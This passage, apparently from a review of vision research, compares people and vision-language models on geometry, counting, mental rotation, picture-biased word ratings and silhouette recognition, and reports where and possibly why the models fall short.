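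In the geometry task, five of six figures followed a rule, such as two lines being parallel, and the sixth broke it. Across 37 rules, models did worse on those that took people longer ($r=-0.73$). In the counting task, pictures contained one to eight shapes, separate or overlapping, in one colour or several. Models did worse as the number of shapes rose, and much worse when shapes overlapped. In the rotation task, participants judged whether two letter-like shapes were the same or mirror images. For rotations of up to 90 degrees, the correlation between people's response times and models' accuracy was −0.88.

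These correlations show that people's response times predict where models fail, but they are weaker evidence of why models fail. In the geometry task, models' accuracy also correlated at 0.75 with people's accuracy, so the rules that took people longest may have been harder in general. Any measure that rises steadily with the number of shapes would also correlate strongly with the models' counting errors.

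Budny and colleagues therefore gave models other ways to work in steps. Models trained to reason reached 99.7% on separate shapes in different colours, presumably because they could list the shapes by colour, but this training brought no significant gain on overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate images with software, counted separate shapes perfectly and was nearly perfect on rotation, but it also did not improve on overlapping shapes.

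The researchers take this as causal evidence for their account. A model can compare the shapes once software has turned one upright, so the remaining difficulty is the rotation itself. The failure with overlapping shapes is more ambiguous. The models may be unable to attend to one outline at a time, or their encoders may not separate the outlines well enough.

People have limits on these tasks too. They can recognise about four to six objects at a glance but have to count larger sets, and they were slower and less accurate with overlapping shapes. They also made more errors at larger rotations, though their accuracy fell less steeply than the models'. People misjudge the classic illusions however long they look, and they make many more mistakes when they have only a fraction of a second, as the volunteers did with altered animals. Their advantage in this study therefore depends partly on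 having time to look again.

### Images that change how models rate words

People can also ignore a picture that is irrelevant to the question. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can do the same by asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how easily a word brings a mental image to mind. The rating is about the word, so an accompanying picture shouldn't affect it. Fifty people rated 500 of the same words, half the time with a blank white image and the other half with a picture that a search tool had found for the word. The table shows how much the picture raised the average rating.

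| | Unrelated picture | Weakly related | Clear match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.05 | +0.38 | +0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +0.43 | +0.53 | +0.52 |
| InternVL3 | +0.30 | +0.61 | +0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.44 | +0.87 | +1.33 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.83 | +1.22 | +1.19 |
| Pixtral | +1.65 | +1.65 | +1.91 |

Pictures also influenced people's ratings, but unrelated pictures made almost no difference. Every model gave higher ratings even when the picture was unrelated, although InternVL3's shift wasn't significantly larger than people's. LLaVA-1.5's ratings shifted about as much as people's when the picture was a clear match, so it differed from people mainly in how much unrelated pictures shifted its ratings.

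The higher ratings reduced accuracy most for words that are hard to picture. On the full list of 2,108 words, Qwen2.5-VL's typical error for these words rose from 1.65 points with a blank image to 2.34 with a picture. For words that are easy to picture, it fell from 1.21 to 1.01. A general upward shift produces both results, because it moves low ratings away from the human ones and high ratings towards them. The improvement on easily pictured words therefore doesn't show that the model used the picture well.

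People and models also did the task under different conditions. The instructions told people that the display could be blank or come from an image dataset, and each person rated 100 words, so they could learn that the pictures were incidental. The models received no such warning. When Jiang and colleagues told them that the image might be irrelevant, errors on words that are hard to picture fell for several models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the participants knew about the task. The relevance labels are also rough, since all three people who assigned them agreed on only 46.2% of the pictures.

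### Recognising objects by their outlines

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 compared image recognition in people and more than 200 neural networks. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026). Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but removed the usual overall outline.

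When only the silhouette was available, the networks did consistently worse than people. None fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. This comparison with people is better evidence of a difference in the use of shape than Chandhok and colleagues' comparison of edge drawings with shuffled photographs. Silhouettes also remove colour and texture, but people could still name the objects.

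The networks varied widely in design and training, so one faulty model can't explain the result. If they have converged, it is on a weakness that people don't share. But matching people in every condition is a strict standard, and applying it fairly requires knowing how closely one person's pattern matches another's. The networks' difficulty with silhouettes also doesn't show how well a VLM's decoder could name silhouettes, since a decoder may combine weak visual evidence in ways that a classifier can't.

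*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the training data is the cause of this blind spot. In ordinary photographs, texture and category usually go together, so a network can learn to name objects without relying on their overall shape. If the training data is the cause, different training should help.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks trained on sequences of views of a scene, together with information about how the viewer was moving. These networks matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. That task is related to naming silhouettes but differs from it. Still, the result shows that neural networks can reach human accuracy on shape when their training makes shape useful.
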